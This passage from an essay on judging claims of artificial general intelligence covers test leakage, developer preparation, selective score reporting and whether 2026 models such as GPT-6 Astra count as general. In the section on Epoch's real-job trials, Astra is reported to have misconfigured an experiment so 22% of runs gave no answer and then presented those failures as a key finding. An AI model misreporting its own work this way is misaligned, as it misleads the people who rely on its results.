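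A demonstration that rules out ten separate systems could still have used three or four. In a later, stricter forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that "no single system" would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The difference between one system and a few matters when a company has several strong models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet confirmed the solution. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and checked it. Even if the proof is correct, it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

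Failing the bet would be weak evidence against generality. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a program must complete at least one of them to reach eight. Most people couldn't do any of the three, and we don't conclude from this that their intelligence is narrow.

### When the developers solve the test

Evans's ANALOGY program passed its test because Evans had already solved that type of puzzle himself. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization to explain why such a success shouldn't count. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations the system hasn't encountered. Developer-aware generalization, which ARC Prize's official scores are meant to measure, is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

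Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has never learned from a photograph, so every photograph is new to it, including the thousand the engineer studied. Only its score on photographs the engineer hasn't seen measures developer-aware generalization. Chollet notes that the two definitions become the same if we count the developer as part of the system, but a claim about a working general AI must not count the developer this way.

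Tasks can also differ in how new they are. Some researchers have tested game-playing programs on levels the programs had never seen, which is better than testing them on the levels they practised. But Chollet objects that these levels are only new samples of a familiar task, since the developers knew the game and could prepare for levels of that kind.

A developer can also simplify a test and solve only the easier version. Roitblat gives the example of Kharagorgiev (2018), who attempted Bongard problems, which show two groups of six drawings and ask what the first group has in common that the second lacks. The answer could be almost any visual idea, such as "the shapes are hollow". Kharagorgiev trained a network on a million images made from 24 basic types of figure, then had it choose which of two drawings belonged with the first group instead of describing the rule. He stated openly that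 he had solved a simplified form, and Roitblat objects that much of the intelligence came from Kharagorgiev himself.

Someone other than the developers should choose the tasks after the developers have finished the program, and the program should receive the tasks in their original form.

### Leaks and close imitations

A hidden test is useful only if neither its content nor something very similar is in the training data. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on its older grid puzzles, the model received each grid as an array of whole numbers. The prompt did not mention ARC or link the numbers to colors, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors ARC uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material.

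The model's knowledge of the color code is good evidence that it had seen the format before, but not that the hidden puzzles had leaked, because it could have learned the code from the public ones. ARC Prize is more concerned that developers can benefit without a leak. They can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble several that the model has already practised. ARC Prize believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it, but we can't tell from the color code alone whether a model practised this way or just saw public data.

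Results from the contest show how much preparation can raise a score. The best entry on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 24% in 2025. In December 2026, ARC Prize announced that the winner had reached 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85%. Frieder's entry got 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which also uses hidden puzzles. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, a commercial model, at 95.8%, which is not much higher. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, and Frieder's system was built on a general-purpose language model, so comparing them doesn't cleanly separate preparation from generality. But if teams that prepare for the format can get about 90% on unseen puzzles, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is no longer strong evidence that a program is general. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

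Another control is to build a test from events that took place after the model's training. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for that model, the company acknowledges that exposure to old software vulnerabilities may have affected its results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. It therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months:

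| Model | Original ExploitBench | Vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39% |

Recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop. The 39% result is more convincing than the 100% result if Astra's training data ended before the vulnerabilities became public. The new test is also better evidence of a real difference between the models, because Astra's lead over Sol in the original test could have come from seeing more of the old cases. But OpenAI built and ran the new version, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

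Readers also need to know who paid for a test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of "new and unpublished" mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. The public didn't learn this until the day OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% on the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The funding does not show that o3 was trained on the problems, but it gives readers reason to ask who had access to them, since unpublished problems can still be shared privately.

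### A small model that beat large ones

Even a score on properly hidden tasks can be misleading about what a system has learned. In June 2025 Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose brain-inspired design combines a slow planning module with a fast working module. HRM had only 27 million weights and was trained on about a thousand puzzles, yet Sapient reported that it scored 41% on the original ARC.

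ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test in which HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less if the model had merely been fitted to the public puzzles, so such fitting alone does not explain the score, which was impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

To find out where the performance came from, the researchers changed one part of the system at a time:

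| Change | Result on the public test puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the brain-inspired design with an ordinary network of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once, instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Make 300 altered copies of each training puzzle, instead of 1,000 | Almost the same |
| Remove all training puzzles except the 400 used in the test | 31%, down from 41% |

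HRM had trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it would later attempt, which was legitimate because the answers it had to produce stayed hidden. The last and most revealing change removed all other puzzles from its training. HRM kept most of its score, so general reasoning skills learned from other puzzles can't have contributed much.

HRM receives a puzzle's input grid and identification code, but not the example pairs, so it must learn during training which transformation belongs to each code. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data unless it is trained again.

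The training program did learn to solve 32 new puzzles from their examples, because it trained and answered in a single run on the hidden test. The run took about nine hours and cost $1.48 per puzzle. This makes the program a fairly good learner of grid puzzles, but it is not evidence of broad reasoning. The skill can also be uneven. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can solve extremely difficult puzzles and still fail one with a single unknown cell.

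This kind of result does not require a special design either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small, ordinary network on the puzzles, again with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network scored 44% on the public test. Vakde fairly describes this as research into learning from few examples. The result is also a useful baseline for anyone who wants to claim much more from a similar score.

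ARC Prize could not have discovered all this from HRM's score. It had to examine the system's parts, which it could do because Sapient had published the code.

### Help that goes unreported

People can also help a program during the test. Goh and colleagues (2024) compared the diagnoses of physicians with access to a language model, physicians without it, and the model alone. Roitblat points out that the researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the supposedly standalone model, while the physicians had only a few minutes to write theirs. He attributes the difference between the groups to the quality of the prompts.

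The same prompt was used for every patient, so it contained no individual diagnosis, and the model still had to diagnose each case. But people wrote the prompt for medical diagnosis, and it would help little with the amplifier. The comparison would have been fairer if the physicians had received the same prompt. Since they did not, readers need to know how long the researchers worked on the prompt and which cases they used to test it.

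Roitblat takes the argument much further. He lists seventeen human contributions to generative AI, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of parameters by gradient descent. He calls the human share "anthropogenic debt" and thinks models with this much of it can't be generally intelligent.

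A report should distinguish general design choices from human help with a particular task. The number of layers is the same whether a model is translating a letter or testing an amplifier, so choosing it solves neither problem. A prompt, a set of training examples or a person's feedback may contain a large part of one solution, so the report should describe them in detail. It should also count what the model does after training as the machine's contribution. For example, Astra wrote a maze solver for an unfamiliar game without anyone supplying one.

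### Figures that change

Sometimes the figures themselves are uncertain. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published its announcement, withdrew it, and published it again with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page:

| Score | First copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
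|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI's post now gives 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 5.5% for Sol again. Not every change favored Astra, since Sol's ExploitBench score and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were fairly normal but wanted companies to explain what had changed in the test.

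Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They described how companies can rerun evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores, which is called "benchmaxxing". They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, which readers need to judge whether chance could explain the difference between the rates of 4.2% and 2%. With 500 items, those rates would mean 21 errors and 10, and two runs of the same model might occasionally differ that much. Chance would be a very poor explanation if the test had 5,000 items, because the same rates would then mean 210 errors and 100.

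Forlini's report is not evidence that OpenAI picked its results dishonestly, but selection can greatly weaken the evidence from a demonstration even when each result is genuine. Suppose the developers run each of the ten hidden, unrelated tasks five times and report only the best attempt. A prepared program that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 67% chance of at least one success per task, and a 31% chance of passing eight or more tasks. A general program would almost certainly pass. The likelihood ratio drops from about 8,700 to about 3, and nobody could detect the drop from the published score.

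OpenAI discloses in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the model's reasoning settings. ARC Prize published the ARC-AGI-3 scores for all six settings. Choosing the best score made little difference with OpenAI's preferred harness but a large one with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

A comparison can also look fair when the systems were tested under different conditions. The Astra post lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol, but The Next Web explains that the two models used different harnesses. The Next Web had itself repeated the comparison without mentioning this. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is smaller but still very large.

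A company might test one model and release another. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 scores by using an internal version. According to Forlini, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### Announcements, theories and single results

Some claims come with no results to examine. In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company whose founders had worked at Google, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". Under the company's own criteria for AGI, a system must teach itself new skills without existing data or human help, without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and with no more energy than a person learning the same skill would use. The company said in its press release that robots had learned new skills in real surroundings without supervision.

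The release doesn't name the skills or report the number of attempts, the failures or the energy used. Energy measurements would be informative because the third criterion is strict. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours over ninety minutes. A robot that learned a skill in that time could use only that much energy, or perhaps a few times as much if we count the whole human body. Integral AI may have built something valuable, but a company with an ordinary robot-learning system could have written the same announcement, so the announcement alone is almost no evidence.

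Even an excellent theory can't show that a particular program finishes in time on a particular computer. A proof can establish that a procedure would eventually solve every problem of some kind, as with Levin search, or that no procedure can, as with Turing's question, so it can refute an overly broad claim of generality. A design document such as *CogPrime Overview* can at most help other researchers find mistakes or build the system.

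If programmers could use a new programming language to write schedulers, translators and fault-finders in a tenth of the usual time, the language would be a very good general method of writing software. However, those results would measure the programmers' productivity.

A single impressive result by a running program is much stronger evidence than any of these, and can rule out some explanations. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Astra can't have memorized that answer, because nobody had it. But a program specialized in mathematics might have done the same, so the result is little evidence of how Astra would handle an obituary or a new video game. The word "helped" also doesn't specify how much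 of the work people did.

### What to publish

ARC Prize's report on Astra is a good model for much of this. It gives the score and cost for every reasoning setting with both harnesses, and compares Astra with people ARC Prize paid to play. Outsiders still can't repeat the test on the private games, because publishing the games would let developers prepare for them. Test designers can reduce this problem by releasing old tasks after replacing them and letting independent evaluators run the new ones.

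A report that claims to demonstrate a working general AI should include:

- the exact version of the program, which must stay the same for every task and for the whole test;
- the complete harness, including its prompts, tools and memory, and anything its makers knew about the tasks;
- the tasks, or a full account of how they were kept secret, with the names of the people who chose them after the developers had fixed the program, and of whoever paid for the work;
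- every attempt, including failures, abandoned runs and results from other settings, along with the number of test items and the reason for any later correction;
- the cost and running time of each attempt, so that readers can recognize a solution that depended on an enormous search;
- all human input, from the hours spent on prompts to any hint, correction or choice among answers during the test;
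- enough access for independent researchers to repeat the test, try new tasks and, where possible, remove parts of the system to find out which ones matter.

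## Whether the models of 2026 meet the definition

None of the best-known claims that general AI had arrived by 2026 came with a report of this kind. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the most careful of these claims in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, where they argued that the leading language models already qualified.

### The argument in *Nature*

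Chen and his three co-authors, all at the University of California San Diego, want to judge models' general intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they can do. They propose using increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. Johnson, who summarized the argument for the university, describes three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

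Much of the argument is that general intelligence does not require anything that individual humans lack. Nobody knows everything, so a general AI need not be perfect. People have false memories, so a model that occasionally makes things up isn't disqualified. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently and we can't, so a general intelligence need not be able to do everything. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so a general intelligence need not move well. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too".

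This argument is persuasive against demands that no person could meet, but less so against requirements that nearly everyone meets. Chen and colleagues are right, for example, that it is unfair to expect instant learning. But new receptionists commonly get better at running a clinic's appointments over several months, and it is reasonable to ask whether a model can do the same.

The tiers also measure difficulty more than breadth. An olympiad medal, like a strong game of chess, is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program, which may have trained on a huge number of competition problems. The same models also hold conversations, write stories and answer medical questions, which is stronger evidence because practice at olympiad geometry would not produce those abilities.

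*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because most of the comment's argument supports the claim that models are general, while the question in its title is about human-level intelligence. A reader could accept that models are general and still doubt that they have human-level intelligence.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a program that does it well will accept an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, who helped popularize the term AGI, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would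 have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

### "AGI has arrived"

The claims became more public in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. "For me personally, I do think we're there," its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He didn't offer a test for AGI, and Siegler quotes a report in which he calls it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, has him expecting that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

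Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had made the same claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported at the time in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* His measure then was whether an AI could create a billion-dollar company, a test he did not mention in September (Fortune, 2026). Unless his March claim was wrong, AGI did not arrive with Astra, and he has not explained what changed between the two claims.

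The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. This financial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond Huang's word, though it doesn't make his claim false.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but criticizes Marcus for pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. I think both complaints are fair. Huang didn't say what he meant by AGI, so no test result could refute his post. A program could also fall short on the ten tasks and still be general.

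Astra almost completely solved ARC Prize's puzzle games with OpenAI's preferred harness, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. When the organization launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most work does not. Walsh, one of the experts interviewed by Information Age, doubts that any single test could be enough, because the "G" stands for "general". That seems right, since a test made of one kind of task can't show that a system is general, however hard the task is.

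### Astra's record on other tests

AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, and found that none is generally accepted. Some had not been tried on Astra. The society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the first two tests in its comparison, which were Turing's imitation game and a test of whether a program can create something its designers can't account for.

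The society also lists scores that OpenAI published for Astra. Adding the scores of OpenAI's previous model shows how quickly some of them rose:

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary computer software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks from a wide range of occupations | 53.6% | 59.3% |
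| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office requests in simulated companies | 18.1% | 41.4% |

These percentages don't measure how close Astra is to a person, and scores on different tests can't be compared directly. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, for example, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. AutomationBench is stricter in one respect, because it gives no credit for a message saying that the work is done. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task creates a small simulated company with customer records and inboxes, gives the model a request, and scores only the data the model leaves behind.

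### Trying the models on real jobs

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested models on the work its staff do. In October it gave six models eleven tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

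Some of the mistakes were serious. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. But Epoch had to remove a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that step.

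Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that again no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although they score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

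These results are strong evidence that the models can't replace the staff of a research organization. They are much weaker evidence that the models aren't general, because most people would also fail if Epoch asked them to both design its charts and plan its experiments. A program that meets 82% of a professional standard across such different jobs, without anyone writing a separate part for each, has considerable breadth. The four conditions test generality more directly.

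### Applying the four conditions

There is little doubt that the models run. Anyone can pay to use Astra, at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes on an OSWorld task, which is slow for some purposes but far shorter than the astronomical running times of Levin search.

Whether each model is a single program is harder to judge. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't count toward Astra, as AGI Society pointed out, because a stronger internal model found it. Astra's own scores also come from slightly different setups. On a programming test called FrontierCode, OpenAI told the model to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes. OpenAI says it didn't write this advice for the test and that its coding agent includes similar advice. A stricter demonstration would keep the whole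 setup fixed. But the same weights produced Astra's results in mathematics and office work, so these differences are small compared with the difference between Deep Blue and Watson.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is a more complicated case, because another model, Opus 5, may answer requests that Fable refuses. Zapier leaves this combination out of its rankings as not directly comparable. The two models together can still be one program if software decides when to switch and uses the same rule for every request, but some of the program's answers would be evidence about Opus 5.

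The protein work that OpenAI announced in November raises the same issue. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. The designs were based on GPT-6.2's ideas, but specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Those models were GPT-6.2's tools if it selected and used them by itself, but if OpenAI's scientists arranged them for this purpose, the scientists did part of the problem-specific work.

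The definition requires that the program solve the problem itself, and Brockman's remarks about computer use are more informative about that condition than his remarks about AGI. He told Stratechery that for two years people had to write a connector for each piece of software before a model could use it, and some software had no interface to connect to. A model that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard doesn't need a connector. Brockman also said that OpenAI had painstakingly written instructions to show its models the right way to do various jobs, and that many of those instructions now make Astra's work worse. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, people are doing less for each problem than they did a year ago.

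*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives an independent example. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to make a game console out of his tiny keyboard, which had a few colored keys, a knob and a joystick. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this. The model examined the keyboard's two control apps to find out how to light the keys and detect turns of the knob, then wrote six games that worked on the first try. Anthropic's developers could hardly have prepared the model for this device, though they certainly trained it to program.

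Mollick had to intervene more in another project, a website recreating a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was accurate but dull. After he complained, it made a children's game with bells to ring, which he also complained about. It also wrote confident interpretations of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but had not found any of them on its own, and Mollick isn't sure how much of this was his own failure to say what he wanted. Telling the model that a website is boring only clarifies the request, but pointing out that the interpretations ignore Auden identifies a mistake in the work, so the person who does that deserves some of the credit for the improvement.

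Developers may also have done some of the task-specific work before release. OpenAI says that Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", and credits this training with better documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI could have skipped it if Astra were never going to do office work, so Astra's office scores are partly evidence of what its trainers did.

That leaves the condition that the problems are many and unrelated. Astra's record in OpenAI's launch post includes:

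- a better bound on unusually large gaps between prime numbers, where one term had not improved for more than 80 years;
- 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design;
- 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test;
- a score of 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing printed string quartets, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A program that proves theorems about primes and one that reads sheet music would share very little code beyond what they need to understand a request. The same is true of most other pairs on the list, and most that include a puzzle game or an office task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) found similar breadth in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, although it did badly at software engineering.

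OpenAI's launch results for Astra don't include any tests with a robot, so a claim about Astra should be limited to problems that someone can present and solve through a computer. That range is still broad. It includes the clinic's timetable, the landlord's letter and the diagnosis of the amplifier, though someone else would have to repair the amplifier.

Within that range, the leading models of 2026 are general in the ordinary sense of the word. They fail often, and their developers prepared them for some of the tasks they do well. But no plausible amount of preparation for office work would also enable them to produce a new result about prime numbers and write a set of games for an undocumented keyboard.

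### Human level, compared with whom?

Whether the models are also at a human level depends on which humans they are compared with. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3, but those players were members of the public. When Epoch compared models with its own specialists, the specialists did better.

The Remote Labor Index also compares models with professionals, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the model's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Fable 5 is no longer the newest model, so the current figure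 may be higher.

A single person would also do badly on this test, so Fable 5's score doesn't by itself show that it is far below human level. If architecture made up a tenth of the projects, an architect who could satisfy 90% of architecture clients and none of the others would score 9%. Fable 5 would score higher overall, but a client who wants a house designed should still hire the architect. Chen and colleagues could fairly say that an individual human is the right comparison for general intelligence, though an employer could just as fairly reply that companies hire a different person for each job.

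Mollick's standard falls between these two. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because its ability varies so much from one part of a task to another. He was impressed by a business plan it wrote, but stopped the experiment before learning whether it could run the business.

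Even much higher scores on tests of paid work would leave some doubt about whether a model meets the definition. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, and finds that their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real jobs also involve finding out what needs doing and fitting it in with other people's work.

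The published results are therefore good evidence that the models don't perform at human level across the whole range, if human level means matching a competent professional at each kind of work. The results don't settle whether the models match an ordinary adult. The models clearly do better in some fields, but few of these tests include ordinary adults for comparison.

### Learning that lasts

The example of the clinic receptionist still counts against the models meeting the definition. After six months, she knows which patients arrive late and which doctor runs over, and she does the whole job faster. A model's weights normally don't change after release, no matter how many timetables it makes.

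The harness can store notes, though. OpenAI's coding agent lets Astra keep notes through a long job and search earlier parts of its work when something is missing from the notes. Brockman regards the choice between storing memories in weights and writing them on a scratchpad as a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. He finds it remarkable how well written notes have worked. He is right to count the notes as part of the program under the criterion for harnesses.

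ARC Prize found that in one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra invented its own shorthand for its notes on the mechanisms on the screen. An entry such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded which colored parts to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. Astra had learned how an unfamiliar machine worked and kept a usable record of it. However, its ARC-AGI-3 score does not measure whether what it learned in one game made the next one easier.

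It is also unclear how well notes can replace practice. A list of late patients is easy to write down, but good judgment about charts is harder to write down, and Fable 5.1 didn't acquire it from Epoch's many examples. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. But this compares the best models at two different times, so it isn't evidence that any one model got better by playing.

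A direct test would be simple but slow. Researchers could let a model work at the clinic for six months, keeping its own notes without anyone correcting them, and then give new scheduling problems to that model and to a fresh copy with an empty memory. If the experienced model did much better, and the same happened in a translation office and a repair shop, that would be strong evidence that the program had learned lasting skills. Without such results, this ability remains unproven for the models of 2026.

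### Disagreements about facts and about words

If two people would still disagree after seeing every possible test result, their dispute is at least partly about the definition rather than the facts.

| Dispute | Would complete test results settle it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas says language models are AGI, while Bach wants a system that learns from far less | No, since both know how much text the models needed | A decision on whether efficiency is part of the definition |
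| Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, while an employer compares them with a specialist in each job | No | A choice of comparison |
| Brockman accepts written notes as learning, while others want the weights to change | Partly, since notes may or may not work as well as practice | A decision on whether the method matters if the results are equally good |
| Huang says AGI has arrived, and Marcus objects | No, since Huang's post gives no definition | A definition from Huang |
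| Some scores may come from preparation for particular tests | Largely, if the tests include new tasks that outsiders chose | Training records, for tests the developers already knew about |

Ben Goertzel, another researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is mostly a factual claim, and the new bound on prime gaps is evidence against it, at least in mathematics, unless people supplied the main idea. OpenAI has published the proof and a shortened record of the model's reasoning, so mathematicians can look for where the idea came from.

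Preparation is harder to investigate because outsiders usually can't see a company's training data. For example, Astra's score for reading string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84. Better vision might be the reason, since the model's score for finding items on a screen also rose, from 76.9% to 92.7%. OpenAI might also have trained it on sheet music. A music publisher could help test these explanations by giving Astra unpublished music in an unusual notation, with a page explaining the symbols.
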